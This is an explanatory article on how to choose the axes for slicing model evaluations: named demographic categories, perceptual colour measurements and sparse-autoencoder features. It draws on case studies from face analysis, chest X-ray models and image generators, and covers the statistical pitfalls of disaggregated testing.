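# Human Categories or Model Features: Choosing the Axes for Slicing Model Evaluations

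## What is an evaluation slice, and what does the choice of axis change?

Evaluators test an AI model by running it on a set of inputs and scoring each output, and they usually report the average score. The average is useful for ranking models, but it can be high even when a model fails badly on one kind of input. Evaluators therefore also sort the inputs into groups, such as algebra and geometry questions or daytime and nighttime photographs, and compute a score for each group. This is called disaggregated evaluation, and machine-learning engineers usually call the groups slices.

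Scores can differ widely between slices. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) cites a breakdown of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, in which the overall score was 54% but scores by topic ranged from 27% to 74%. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues) describes a necktie detector deliberately trained to have such a gap, using photographs in which ties and eyeglasses tended to appear together. The detector correctly classified 99.1% of the people without ties, but only 51.9% of the people without ties who wore glasses. Someone who split the same photographs by hair colour might well have missed the problem.

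A slice is a subset of the evaluation inputs that share some attribute and are scored separately. The attribute is the axis. It can be categorical (topic, language) or continuous (age, brightness), but a continuous axis needs cut points to divide it into slices. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) cut numeric attributes into ranges, such as ages 20 to 29. The choice of cut points can also change the result.

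To use an axis, an evaluator needs a slicing function, a rule that returns 1 for inputs in the slice and 0 for the rest. *Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a developer whose self-driving car misses cyclists at night. The developer writes one rule that uses pixel brightness to tell night from day, and another that runs an existing bicycle detector on the image. Both rules make mistakes. A well-lit street can be classified as daytime, and a bicycle detector that struggles in the dark will miss exactly the images the developer is looking for. Including images that don't belong in the slice also dilutes the measured error rate. If a model fails on 40% of a slice and 2.5% of everything else, and the rule lets in one wrong image for every three right ones, the measured error rate will be about 31%.

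The performance gap is the accuracy on all inputs minus the accuracy on the slice, so a positive gap means that the model does worse on the slice than overall. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) use this definition and say that a model "underperforms" on a slice only if the gap exceeds some minimum, such as 20 percentage points. Chung and colleagues instead compare the slice with the remaining inputs. If the slice makes up a share *s* of the inputs, the gap against all inputs is (1 − *s*) times the gap against the rest, so for a slice containing half the inputs, the first gap is half the second.

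### Where axes come from

Most evaluations use named categories, such as age group, topic or type of harm, which people define in words before testing. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, list task types, product lines and user segments as typical divisions for systems built on language models. People know what such an axis means from the start, but the model's errors may not follow it.

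An axis can also come from a perceptual space, a set of coordinates in which distance approximates how different things look to people. The standard example for colour is CIELAB, which the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1976. Its L* coordinate measures lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. Its a* and b* coordinates place a colour on a plane, where the angle gives the hue. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) uses lightness to measure skin tone in photographs and hue angle to measure skin hue, whereas earlier fairness tests had mostly used a single scale from light to dark. An evaluator can then slice by these measurements without first deciding how many kinds of skin there are.

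The remaining source is the model itself. A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, and at each layer it produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Such a list can serve as an embedding, a representation in which inputs that the model treats alike lie close together. The individual numbers seldom correspond to anything a person could name, so researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the list in more usable terms. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form. From the activations **h**, the SAE computes

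z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), and from z a reconstruction ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The SAE learns the values of the W's and b's, and the function σ sets most entries of z to zero and leaves none negative. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², and some versions add a penalty on the number or size of active entries. Each entry of z is an internal feature, and its value is how strongly the feature responds. A slicing function can then return 1 if that value passes some threshold and 0 otherwise. Another model usually generates a short feature label, such as "dates and numeric sequences", from the passages that activate the feature most strongly. A wrong label would not change the slice, because the slice depends on the activation.

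### The same errors on two axes

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong, so its overall accuracy is 90%. An evaluator divides the inputs by a named category with two values, A and B, and then by whether some internal feature is active.

| Axis | Slice | Inputs | Errors | Error rate | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named category | A | 500 | 50 | 10% | 0 points |
| Named category | B | 500 | 50 | 10% | 0 points |
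| Internal feature | Active | 200 | 80 | 40% | 30 points |
| Internal feature | Inactive | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | −7.5 points |

The model's error rate is the same in both categories, but four fifths of its errors fall in the one fifth of inputs where the feature is active. Both breakdowns are correct, and all the figures in the table follow if the feature is active on 100 inputs from each category, with 40 errors in each hundred, and each category has 10 errors among its remaining 400 inputs.

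Swapping the labels reverses the result, so the example doesn't favor internal features in general. Suppose the 200 troublesome inputs are the ones in Portuguese, and the feature responds to half of the Portuguese inputs and half of the others, regardless of difficulty. Splitting by the named category now gives error rates of 40% and 2.5%, while splitting by the feature gives 10% on both sides. Which kind of axis lines up with a model's errors is an empirical question, and the answer may differ across models and tasks.

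Slicing by two axes together can reveal a disparity that slicing by either one alone misses. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts only black men and white women, in a population where race and gender are independent and evenly split. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but rejects every black woman and every white man.

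Concentrated errors are also easy to produce after the fact. A slicing function that returns 1 for exactly the 100 inputs the model got wrong gives a slice with a 100% error rate, but nobody learns anything from it. Kearns and colleagues make this point about fairness, noting that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of people it misclassified. A gap counts in favor of an axis only if it persists on inputs that weren't used to choose the axis.

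### Why nobody can slice by everything

Trying every axis and every combination quickly produces more slices than inputs. Ten yes/no attributes already produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, so with the 1,000 inputs in the example, the average cell would contain less than one input. If a slice may also leave some attributes open ("Portuguese, any length, any topic"), each attribute has three settings and the count rises to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Internal features increase the number further, since a single SAE can supply tens of thousands of axes before any are combined.

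A slice can be too small to support a conclusion. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many members of a group a classifier must refuse before a statistical test can call the group disadvantaged. If the classifier refuses 30% of people overall, it must refuse at least 6 members of a group of 10. If it refuses 90% overall, the group must have at least 35 members, even when the classifier refuses all of them.

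Real audits run into this limit. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) reports that a content-moderation system wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe items whose language was unclear and 4 of 46 safe items in English, a gap of almost 8 percentage points. In a simulation, a test on samples of that size would detect a true difference as large as the observed one only about 11% of the time. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the system would have to flag roughly half of the safe items in unclear language. The samples are therefore too small to show either that the gap is real or that the system is even-handed.

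One partial remedy is to grade more inputs, since the variance of a slice's estimated score is inversely proportional to the number graded. When that costs too much, Kawano and colleagues offer another partial remedy: they pull each noisy estimate toward a pattern fitted across all the slices, and pull hardest where the labels are fewest. This improved the estimates on the two datasets they studied. But the method assumes that the slices resemble one another to some degree, and the slice that matters most to a safety evaluator may be small and unlike any other.

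Then there is the problem of looking many times. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of the cases where no gap exists, so 1,000 such tests yield about 50 false alarms on a model with no gaps at all. The trouble starts much sooner: Chung and colleagues work out that eight independent tests already carry a 34% chance of at least one. Searching for the worst slice also inflates its score. If the 100 errors in the example fell at random, a slice of 200 inputs would contain 20 of them on average, but the worst of 1,000 random slices of that size would typically contain a little over 30. An evaluator who reported only that slice would announce an error rate of about 16% where the true rate is 10%. (The 80 errors in the table are far outside what such a search could turn up by luck.)

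The Bonferroni correction, the crudest option, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, the threshold for each slice falls to 0.005%, and many real gaps in small slices would fail to meet it. Chung and colleagues prefer α-investing, which keeps a running allowance for false alarms. Each test uses some of the allowance, and each discovery adds some back. They also require a minimum effect size, because a gap in a very large slice can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Effect size is the difference in average loss (a penalty for wrong or badly unsure predictions) relative to how much the loss varies from input to input.

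Neither correction makes the search easy. Kearns and colleagues proved that checking a classifier for unfairness across a rich family of groups is computationally as hard as a learning problem that is intractable in the worst case, even for groups defined by simple combinations of attributes. Ordinary learning algorithms often work in practice, but they aren't guaranteed to find the worst group. So evaluators have to choose their axes and need reasons for their choice.

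### What makes an axis a good one

The most basic requirement is that an axis expose failures. It should separate inputs on which the model does badly from inputs on which it does well, by a margin that passes the checks above. Even then, the gap needs interpreting. Bohacek and colleagues caution that a model may score badly where a feature is active merely because those questions are the hardest.

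People also have to understand the slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues, who built the slice-finding algorithm Domino, ask that a slice be coherent, meaning that its members fit one recognisable description. But coherence is easy to overrate. Johnson and colleagues showed people slices found by algorithms and asked them to describe where the model was failing. The number of images in a slice that matched a person's description was not significantly associated with whether the model actually underperformed on images fitting that description.

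Stability requires that an axis come out much the same when someone rebuilds it. For named categories, this mostly means that different annotators, or different versions of a rule, agree on what belongs. For internal features, retraining the sparse autoencoder (SAE) can change the features themselves. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, with 131,000 features on the model Llama 3 8B, just 30% of the features were common to different runs. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar test with 96 training runs on the older and smaller GPT-2, using about 16,000 features, and found that a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs on average. Many features recurred in almost every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few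 fell in between. The models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ, so neither percentage is a general rate. An evaluator can still publish the SAE so that others can rebuild the slice exactly, but instability undermines the claim that the slice marks a division the model itself makes.

Evaluators often compare models, for instance to decide whether a new version can safely replace an old one. Chung and colleagues subtract the old model's loss from the new model's on each input and search for slices where the difference is large. This works well when the slices are defined by a named category or a colour measurement, because these are properties of the input and don't change with the model. Features are specific to one model, but evaluators can still group inputs by the old model's features and score the new model on each group. However, those groups may not correspond to anything in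 the new model, in which case they lack the closeness to the model that was the reason for using features.

Finally, people must be able to act on the result. Johnson and colleagues imagine a company learning that its driving model misses stop signs in snow. The company could collect more snowy footage or delay the launch in places where it snows. A folder of misclassified photographs with no description supports neither decision. A wrong description can be worse than none, because if the model already detects stop signs well in snow, the extra training effort is wasted and may harm its performance elsewhere.

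## What do named human categories reveal and hide?

Named categories are still the usual axis for an evaluation, and an audit of face-analysis software shows how useful they can be. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that labelled photographs of faces "male" or "female". The test set was portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Buolamwini and Gebru chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and because average skin colour differs so much between the African and the Nordic countries. Existing test sets couldn't support a comparison by both gender and skin colour. IJB-A, for example, had about 22 darker-skinned women among its 500 people.

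Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the faces by skin type instead of race, because skin colour varies widely within a racial category and the categories differ between countries. A dermatologist gave each face one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", partly because a type judged from a photograph can easily be off by one. The scale is coarse for dark skin (three of the six types can apply to people seen as white) and doesn't record hue. For gender, the annotators relied on names, titles and appearance, and used only the two labels the software could return.

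| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on darker faces, but this average combines 34.5% for darker women with 0.7% for darker men, the group it classified best. For Microsoft, the error rate for darker women was higher than the separate effects of gender and skin type would predict. Its error rate was 1.7 points higher for lighter women than for lighter men, and 6.0 points higher for darker men. Adding these differences predicts 7.7% for darker women, but the actual rate was 20.8%. Separate results for women and for darker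 faces don't reveal this gap. It is a milder version of the fairness gerrymandering that Kearns and colleagues had described, found in products already on sale.

Image quality can't fully explain the result. The European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African parliament alone, where the portraits were good and skin types varied most. Microsoft's software made no mistakes there on men or lighter women, but it misclassified 23.8% of the darker women. The researchers noted that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data, and their labels couldn't separate these possible causes.

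### What finer attributes explain

Separating them requires photographs with far more recorded about each person. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes such a collection, FHIBE, built at Sony AI, with 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people pictured signed consent forms, written to meet the EU's data-protection law, that explained how Sony would use their images and biometric data. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn images as far as it can.

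The subjects reported most of the attributes themselves, including age, ancestry, skin tone, hairstyle and what they were doing. Annotators added visible features such as head pose and body outlines. Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns because people usually disclose them more readily than gender identity, and for ancestry because it is more stable across countries than race. Self-reporting avoids having strangers guess someone's ancestry from a face, but Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, say that the dataset accepts answers about age and pronouns as given because there is no way to check them. Vendors also paid more for people who were hard to recruit, which gave others a reason to pose as them. Sony removed 3,848 images after checks for suspicious submissions.

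All this cost roughly $760,000 for images and fixed expenses, not counting staff time, or about $74 for each image kept. Even at that price, half of the 1,234 groups formed by crossing age band, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone have nine images or fewer. When comparing the best and worst groups, Xiang and colleagues dropped every group with fewer than ten people and applied the Bonferroni correction.

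The finer attributes explained several gaps. Face detectors found people who use "she" more reliably than people who use "he". For one detector, RetinaFace, this was partly because of pictures with no visible hair. The men in these pictures were often bald, which made their faces harder to find, while the women usually wore close-fitting head coverings that left the outline of the face clear. Face-parsing models, which label the parts of a face, did worse on older people, largely because they handled grey and white facial hair badly. Face-verification models, which check whether two photographs show the same person, were less accurate for women, and the researchers traced this to the greater variety in women's hairstyles.

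Person detectors were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE but for lighter skin on FACET, an older dataset. When Xiang and colleagues looked only at FHIBE images in which most of the body was visible, one of the detectors showed no significant difference by skin tone. That suggests the gap came from partly hidden bodies, though the smaller set of images could also have made a real difference harder to detect. Group rankings also don't carry over well from one model to another. RetinaFace did worst on men of African ancestry with fairly light skin, while another face detector, MTCNN, did best on women of the same ancestry and skin type.

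### Why law and repair need recognisable groups

Even if baldness explains a gap between pronoun groups, evaluators still have reason to slice by pronoun. That gap is what prompted the search for a cause, and the pronoun groups are the ones that can complain. Buolamwini and Gebru define accountability as reporting performance on demographic and phenotypic groups and working to close the gaps. A person can check whether a company has done that for women over 60, but nobody can hold a company to account for its error rate on inputs that activate an unlabelled internal feature.

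The EU's AI Act also refers to groups of people. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for a high-risk system must include, "when appropriate, its performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends it to be used. The law firm CMS says Article 10 requires training, validation and test sets to have "appropriate statistical properties", where applicable also for the groups the system will serve. The quoted clause in Article 13 doesn't name the groups or set a maximum performance gap between them, and "when appropriate" is open to interpretation.

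Many companies also don't have to meet these duties yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which matters because a company can't compute results by ethnicity without knowing people's ethnicity.

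Recognisable groups also help developers fix a model, though finer attributes often help more. Once a developer knows that hairstyles cause the errors in face verification, the sensible fix is to make the model robust to changes of hairstyle, which is quicker and less intrusive than collecting thousands more photographs of women.

A duty to report by group still leaves someone to draw the groups. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites work by Simson and colleagues in which merging groups differently, or excluding some people, changed the fairness scores of a model whose predictions stayed the same. Age bands are an obvious case. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, warns that badly placed cut points can hide a small failing slice entirely, and offers a test that needs none. The auditor sorts people by age, takes each prediction error R (the prediction minus the true value), subtracts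 the average error R̄, and keeps a running total:

W(t) = (1 / (σ√n)) · Σ (R₍ᵢ₎ − R̄), summed over the youngest fraction t of the n people.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If the errors are unrelated to age, the total stays near zero. If the model starts to underestimate people at age 58, the total rises until that age and then falls, so its peak shows where to split the data. A change is significant at the 5% level if the total moves more than 1.358 from zero. A second test, using squared errors, checks for ages at which predictions become more erratic without becoming biased. Both tests work only for recorded attributes.

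### The patients a disease label lumps together

An audit table that shows no gaps between age or sex groups can mean that there is no disparity, that the auditor checked the wrong attributes, or that a group was too small for a disparity to show. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of audits for clinical risk models, points out that the table looks the same in all three cases. The classic example of checking the wrong attributes comes from chest X-rays.

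A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. It can kill within hours if untreated. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model trained on a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or not.

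The model's overall AUC was 0.87. (AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing would get 0.5.) The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain, whom doctors had already treated, but only 0.77 for patients without one, who most needed a diagnosis. About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflected the treated patients.

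Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call it hidden stratification when one label covers several kinds of case that nobody has recorded separately. It also affected a hip fracture model, which detected 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones. The researchers describe three ways to look for such groups. Experts can list and label the subtypes in advance, but they will miss any they don't think of. They can read through the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare pattern. Or an algorithm can cluster the images and pick out clusters with many errors. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothoraces in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error one. But on a set of bone X-rays, the same method failed to separate images with metal implants from the rest. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*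 (2026) notes that slicing by recorded attributes can't pick up differences in the image signal itself.

Hidden groups can also produce a gap between named ones. Several studies found that chest X-ray models performed differently on men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. Researchers suspected anatomy, but a test ruled out one candidate, breast shadows. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, used slice discovery, which looks for clusters of similar images with many errors, and the clusters pointed to chest drains. Their pneumothorax model was consistently more confident when a drain was visible, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Drains weren't equally common in the two sexes. In one dataset, 49.5% of men with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women. In the other, CheXpert, the difference was among people without a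 pneumothorax, where 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain.

Olesen and colleagues then built a CheXpert test set in which drains were equally common in men and women. The gap was highly significant in the ordinary test set (p < 0.001) but not significant in the balanced one (p > 0.1). This is good evidence that drains account for much of the gap, although the non-significant result doesn't rule out a remaining difference, and the best and worst clusters also differed in the patients' other illnesses. The drain labels are also questionable. Some came from non-experts, and they put the share of drained pneumothoraces below 50%, far from the 80% that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in their test set from the same collection.

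The method also identified heart-monitor wires as a possible new source of error in detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The researchers labelled 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters. Among patients without the condition, the wires appeared in 95% of images from the worst cluster and 10% from the best. Among patients with it, they appeared in 50% from the worst and 99% from the best. This pattern is consistent with the model treating the wires as a sign of disease, but the researchers did not test whether this explains a gap between men and women.

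In these studies, comparing results by sex helped show that a model had a problem but did little to identify the cause. Such a comparison can also miss a problem entirely. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five models that answer questions about images whether a given condition was visible in a chest X-ray. They crossed two sexes, three age bands, seven conditions and "present" or "absent", and drew 72 images for each of the 84 combinations, 6,048 in all. They found no disparity by sex or age after correcting for multiple tests. Yet two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision, answered "no" to every question about pneumothorax. They missed all 432 cases, but because the condition was present in half of those images for each sex, their accuracy on these questions was exactly 50% for both men and women.

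Both models also failed on a second dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. They missed all 432, including the 144 largest. The models' activations did contain some of the missing information, since a simple classifier trained on them could tell images with a pneumothorax from images without one, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. Still, a named category exposed the failure, because diagnosis happened to be the right one to split by.

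### Why equal scores don't show that a model is fair

Kale and Bajwa balanced their cases because a gap between groups can come from the mix of cases rather than the model. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show more generally that even the best possible model will usually score differently on groups that differ in the real world. Equal performance is therefore an unreliable sign of fairness.

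Suppose a model predicts a disease in two groups of people from a blood test that comes back high or low. In both groups, 60% of people with a high result have the disease, and 10% of people with a low result do. The model estimates these risks exactly and flags anyone whose risk is above 50%, which means everyone with a high result. The groups differ only in how common high results are.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
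|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High results (all flagged) | 200 | 600 |
| People with the disease | 200 | 400 |
| Ill and flagged | 120 | 360 |
| Ill and missed | 80 | 40 |
| Well but flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 72% |
| Share of ill people flagged | 60% | 90% |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 60% | 60% |

The model is less accurate for Group 2, but it detects a much smaller share of the ill people in Group 1. Yet it applies the same correct rule to everybody, and no model limited to this blood test could be more accurate in either group. Without better information, we could equalise the accuracies only by making 120 extra mistakes in Group 1, which would help nobody.

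If the model's score R and the true outcome Y are jointly independent of the group A, every metric that depends only on scores and outcomes is equal across groups. Pfohl and colleagues examine the ways groups can differ and find that optimal prediction does not guarantee this independence in any of them. The example is a case of covariate shift, where the mix of inputs differs between groups but the same input carries the same risk. In outcome shift, the same input carries a different risk in each group. In label shift, the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both. In presentation shift, it is equally common in both groups but looks different.

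A good model can usually satisfy sufficiency, meaning that people with the same score have the same risk whatever their group, as in the last row of the table. It generally can't also satisfy separation, which requires the spread of scores among ill people to be the same in both groups, and likewise among well people.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison to the usual table. The evaluator picks a control variable V that might explain the gap and computes

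T_a = (average performance in group a) − M_a,

where M_a is the performance of the model on the whole population, reweighted so that V is distributed as it is in group a. In the example, let V be the blood test. The model is right for 60% of people with high results and 90% of people with low ones. With Group 1's mix this gives 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84%, and with Group 2's mix 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 90% = 72%. Both match the table, so T_a is zero for each group and the mix of test results explains the whole gap.

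Testing whether T_a differs from zero amounts to testing conditional independence, meaning whether scores and outcomes still depend on group once V is fixed. When V is the model's own score, this is a test of sufficiency. Pfohl and colleagues tried the approach on US census data, split by race and ethnicity. When the task was to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, the inputs explained much of the difference in performance between groups. When it was to predict who had public health insurance, they generally didn't, and adding a person's group to the model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group.

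Bad models can pass the controlled comparison, a serious weakness that the researchers acknowledge. A model that never flags anyone is right for 40% of people with high blood test results and 90% of people with low ones, which makes it right for 80% of Group 1 and 60% of Group 2. Controlling for the blood test brings T_a to zero here too, even though the model misses everyone who is ill.

Unrepresentative data cause a different problem. If doctors tested ill members of one group less often, many of those members would be missing from the records. A model could fit those records perfectly and still underestimate the group's risk, and no test on the records alone would reveal the error. The evaluator has to make an assumption about who got tested. Statistics also can't settle whether a gap is unjust. If high results are more common in Group 2 because its members live with worse air or medical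 care, a gap "explained" by the blood test may still be an injustice, even though the model didn't create it.

The chest drains show how much depends on the choice of V. Olesen and colleagues in effect controlled for drains by balancing them between men and women, and the gap was no longer significant. In the blood-test example, that result would mean the model was not at fault. With the drains, it identifies the fault, because a drain is a treatment and a model that detects pneumothorax should not rely on it. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what a chest drain is.

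## Can axes be measured from human perception?

Buolamwini and Gebru relied on a dermatologist to judge each face's skin type. *Beyond Skin Tone* measures skin colour instead, using the CIELAB lightness L* and the hue angle

h* = arctan(b*/a*).

A higher a* means a redder colour and a higher b* means a yellower one, so a hue angle of 0° is pure red, 90° is pure yellow, and skin falls in between.

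To get a single skin colour from a photograph of a face, the researchers find the skin with a segmentation model, convert its pixels to CIELAB and group them into five clusters. They drop the two darkest clusters, which are often shadow or facial hair, and average the other three, giving larger clusters more weight. A face counts as light if L* is above 60 and dark otherwise, and as yellow if h* is above 55° and red otherwise. Both cut-offs come from a dermatology article about measuring skin with instruments.

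Suppose two patches of skin have the same lightness, L* = 60, but one has (a*, b*) = (15, 15) and the other has (10, 20). They are identical on a light-to-dark scale, but their hue angles are arctan(1) = 45° and arctan(2) ≈ 63°, so the first is redder and the second yellower. The straight-line distance between them in CIELAB is √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1. For comparison, *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024) reports an average distance of 3.5 between the left and right sides of people's faces, measured with a calibrated instrument.

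Dermatologists often use the individual typology angle instead, arctan((L* − 50)/b*), which mixes lightness with yellowness because it includes b*. The two patches score about 34° and 27°, and the usual boundary between light and dark skin is 28°. One patch would therefore count as light and the other as dark, even though they have the same L*. Keeping L* and h* separate avoids this.

*Beyond Skin Tone* applied the two cut-offs to CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs, and FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs from Flickr.

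| Skin colour | CelebAMask-HQ | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Light and red | 47.0% | 52.8% |
| Light and yellow | 27.5% | 13.4% |
| Dark and red | 19.3% | 29.1% |
| Dark and yellow | 6.3% | 4.7% |

Two image generators trained on FFHQ produced almost the same shares. Dark, yellow faces made up 4.8% of one generator's output and 4.6% of the other's. A developer who checked only lightness could miss this kind of imbalance. In a third collection, whose subjects had reported their own ethnicity, lightness was enough to separate Black subjects from white ones, but most Asian subjects differed from the others by being on the yellow side. Photographs of Black and white people alone would have covered the whole range from light to dark.

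### Which errors follow hue?

The researchers also tested the algorithm Twitter used to crop images. They gave it 22,500 pairs of faces and recorded which face it kept. It chose light skin over dark about 61% of the time and red skin over yellow about 58% of the time. Since hue varied with ethnicity in these photographs, the result for hue could come from some other facial feature.

To address that problem, the researchers used an image generator to make the faces in CelebAMask-HQ redder or yellower without changing their lightness, then ran commercial smile detectors on the edited photographs. When the faces became redder, Microsoft's accuracy on people who weren't smiling fell from 80.8% to 69.8%, and Amazon's fell from 93.7% to 86.4%. Hue had little effect on the same companies' gender classifiers, but lighter skin made them more likely to classify men as women.

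The editing tool sometimes changed the background or the direction of a person's gaze, so the researchers compared the edited faces with versions that had passed through the same tool without a colour change. This removes errors caused by the tool in general, but if the edit for redness also moved the corners of the mouth, the effect of that movement would still look like an effect of hue.

The evidence from face verification is weaker. The FaceNet model's accuracy was 94.9% for people with red skin and 93.8% for people with yellow skin. The test had only 1,000 pairs of photographs, so the standard error of that 1.1-point difference is at least 1.4 points. Another model, ArcFace, scored highest on dark, yellow skin, the rarest combination in the two datasets above.

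### Measuring the output of image generators

The same measurements work on model-generated faces. In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) prompted three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of people, covering 93 stigmatised identities such as having psoriasis or a criminal record. They generated 50 images per prompt with each version. Average lightness fell from 66.5 in version 1.5 to 59.6 in version 2.1 and 57.5 in version XL, while the average hue angle rose from 41.7° to 44.3°, then 51.6°. Between the last two versions, lightness changed by only two points, but the skin became noticeably less red.

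Skin tones also became more alike. Wilson and colleagues measured this with ΔE, a refined version of distance in CIELAB. Identical colours have a ΔE of 0, and opposites such as black and white have a ΔE of 100. An earlier study of faces had found that people can barely distinguish skin tones less than 5 apart. In version XL, 67% of the images were less than 5 from the average for their prompt, compared with about 30% in each of the older versions.

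In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared these measurements with named racial categories. They used 150 prompts that mentioned an occupation, a place or a surname, and generated 100 images per prompt with each of three models. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned each face to a racial category, and the researchers compared the mix of categories with US census figures, using a distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from the census at 0.45, while Google's Imagen 4 Fast and the German model Flux Schnell both scored 0.31.

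Stable Diffusion produced the widest range of skin tones, while Imagen's were the lightest and least varied. Even among faces that Gemini classified as Black, average lightness was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion, 48.0 for Flux and 50.1 for Imagen. Counting the faces in each category would not reveal the difference of almost 19 points between Stable Diffusion and Imagen. Mucher and colleagues asked for plain, ID-style portraits to keep the images comparable, but they warn that lighting and shadows can still distort the measurements.

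### Lighting, make-up and human raters

*Beyond Skin Tone* measures apparent skin colour, the colour in the photograph. When software changed the direction and strength of the light on a face, its lightness (L*) moved by up to 6 points, while the hue angle stayed about the same. The same face could therefore go from an L* of 63 to 57, and from "light" to "dark".

Whether this matters depends on the claim an evaluator wants to make. Apparent colour is a reasonable axis for finding images on which a model fails, because the model receives only the photograph. But the dark slice will also contain light-skinned people photographed in dim rooms. If the model does poorly on dim photographs, the evaluator may wrongly conclude that it does poorly on dark-skinned people.

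*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) measured skin tone in 3,200 images that Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 generated from neutral prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". To try to remove the effect of lighting, Balestri corrected the colours using the brightest pixels in the background. The measurement also excluded the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. Gemini's faces were darker on average, by more than 1.6 steps on a ten-step scale for the prompt "a person". However, a classifier labelled 94% of Gemini's faces as women, compared with 29% of GPT's, and the women often wore blush. Blush makes skin measure as redder and darker, so make-up may account for part of the difference.

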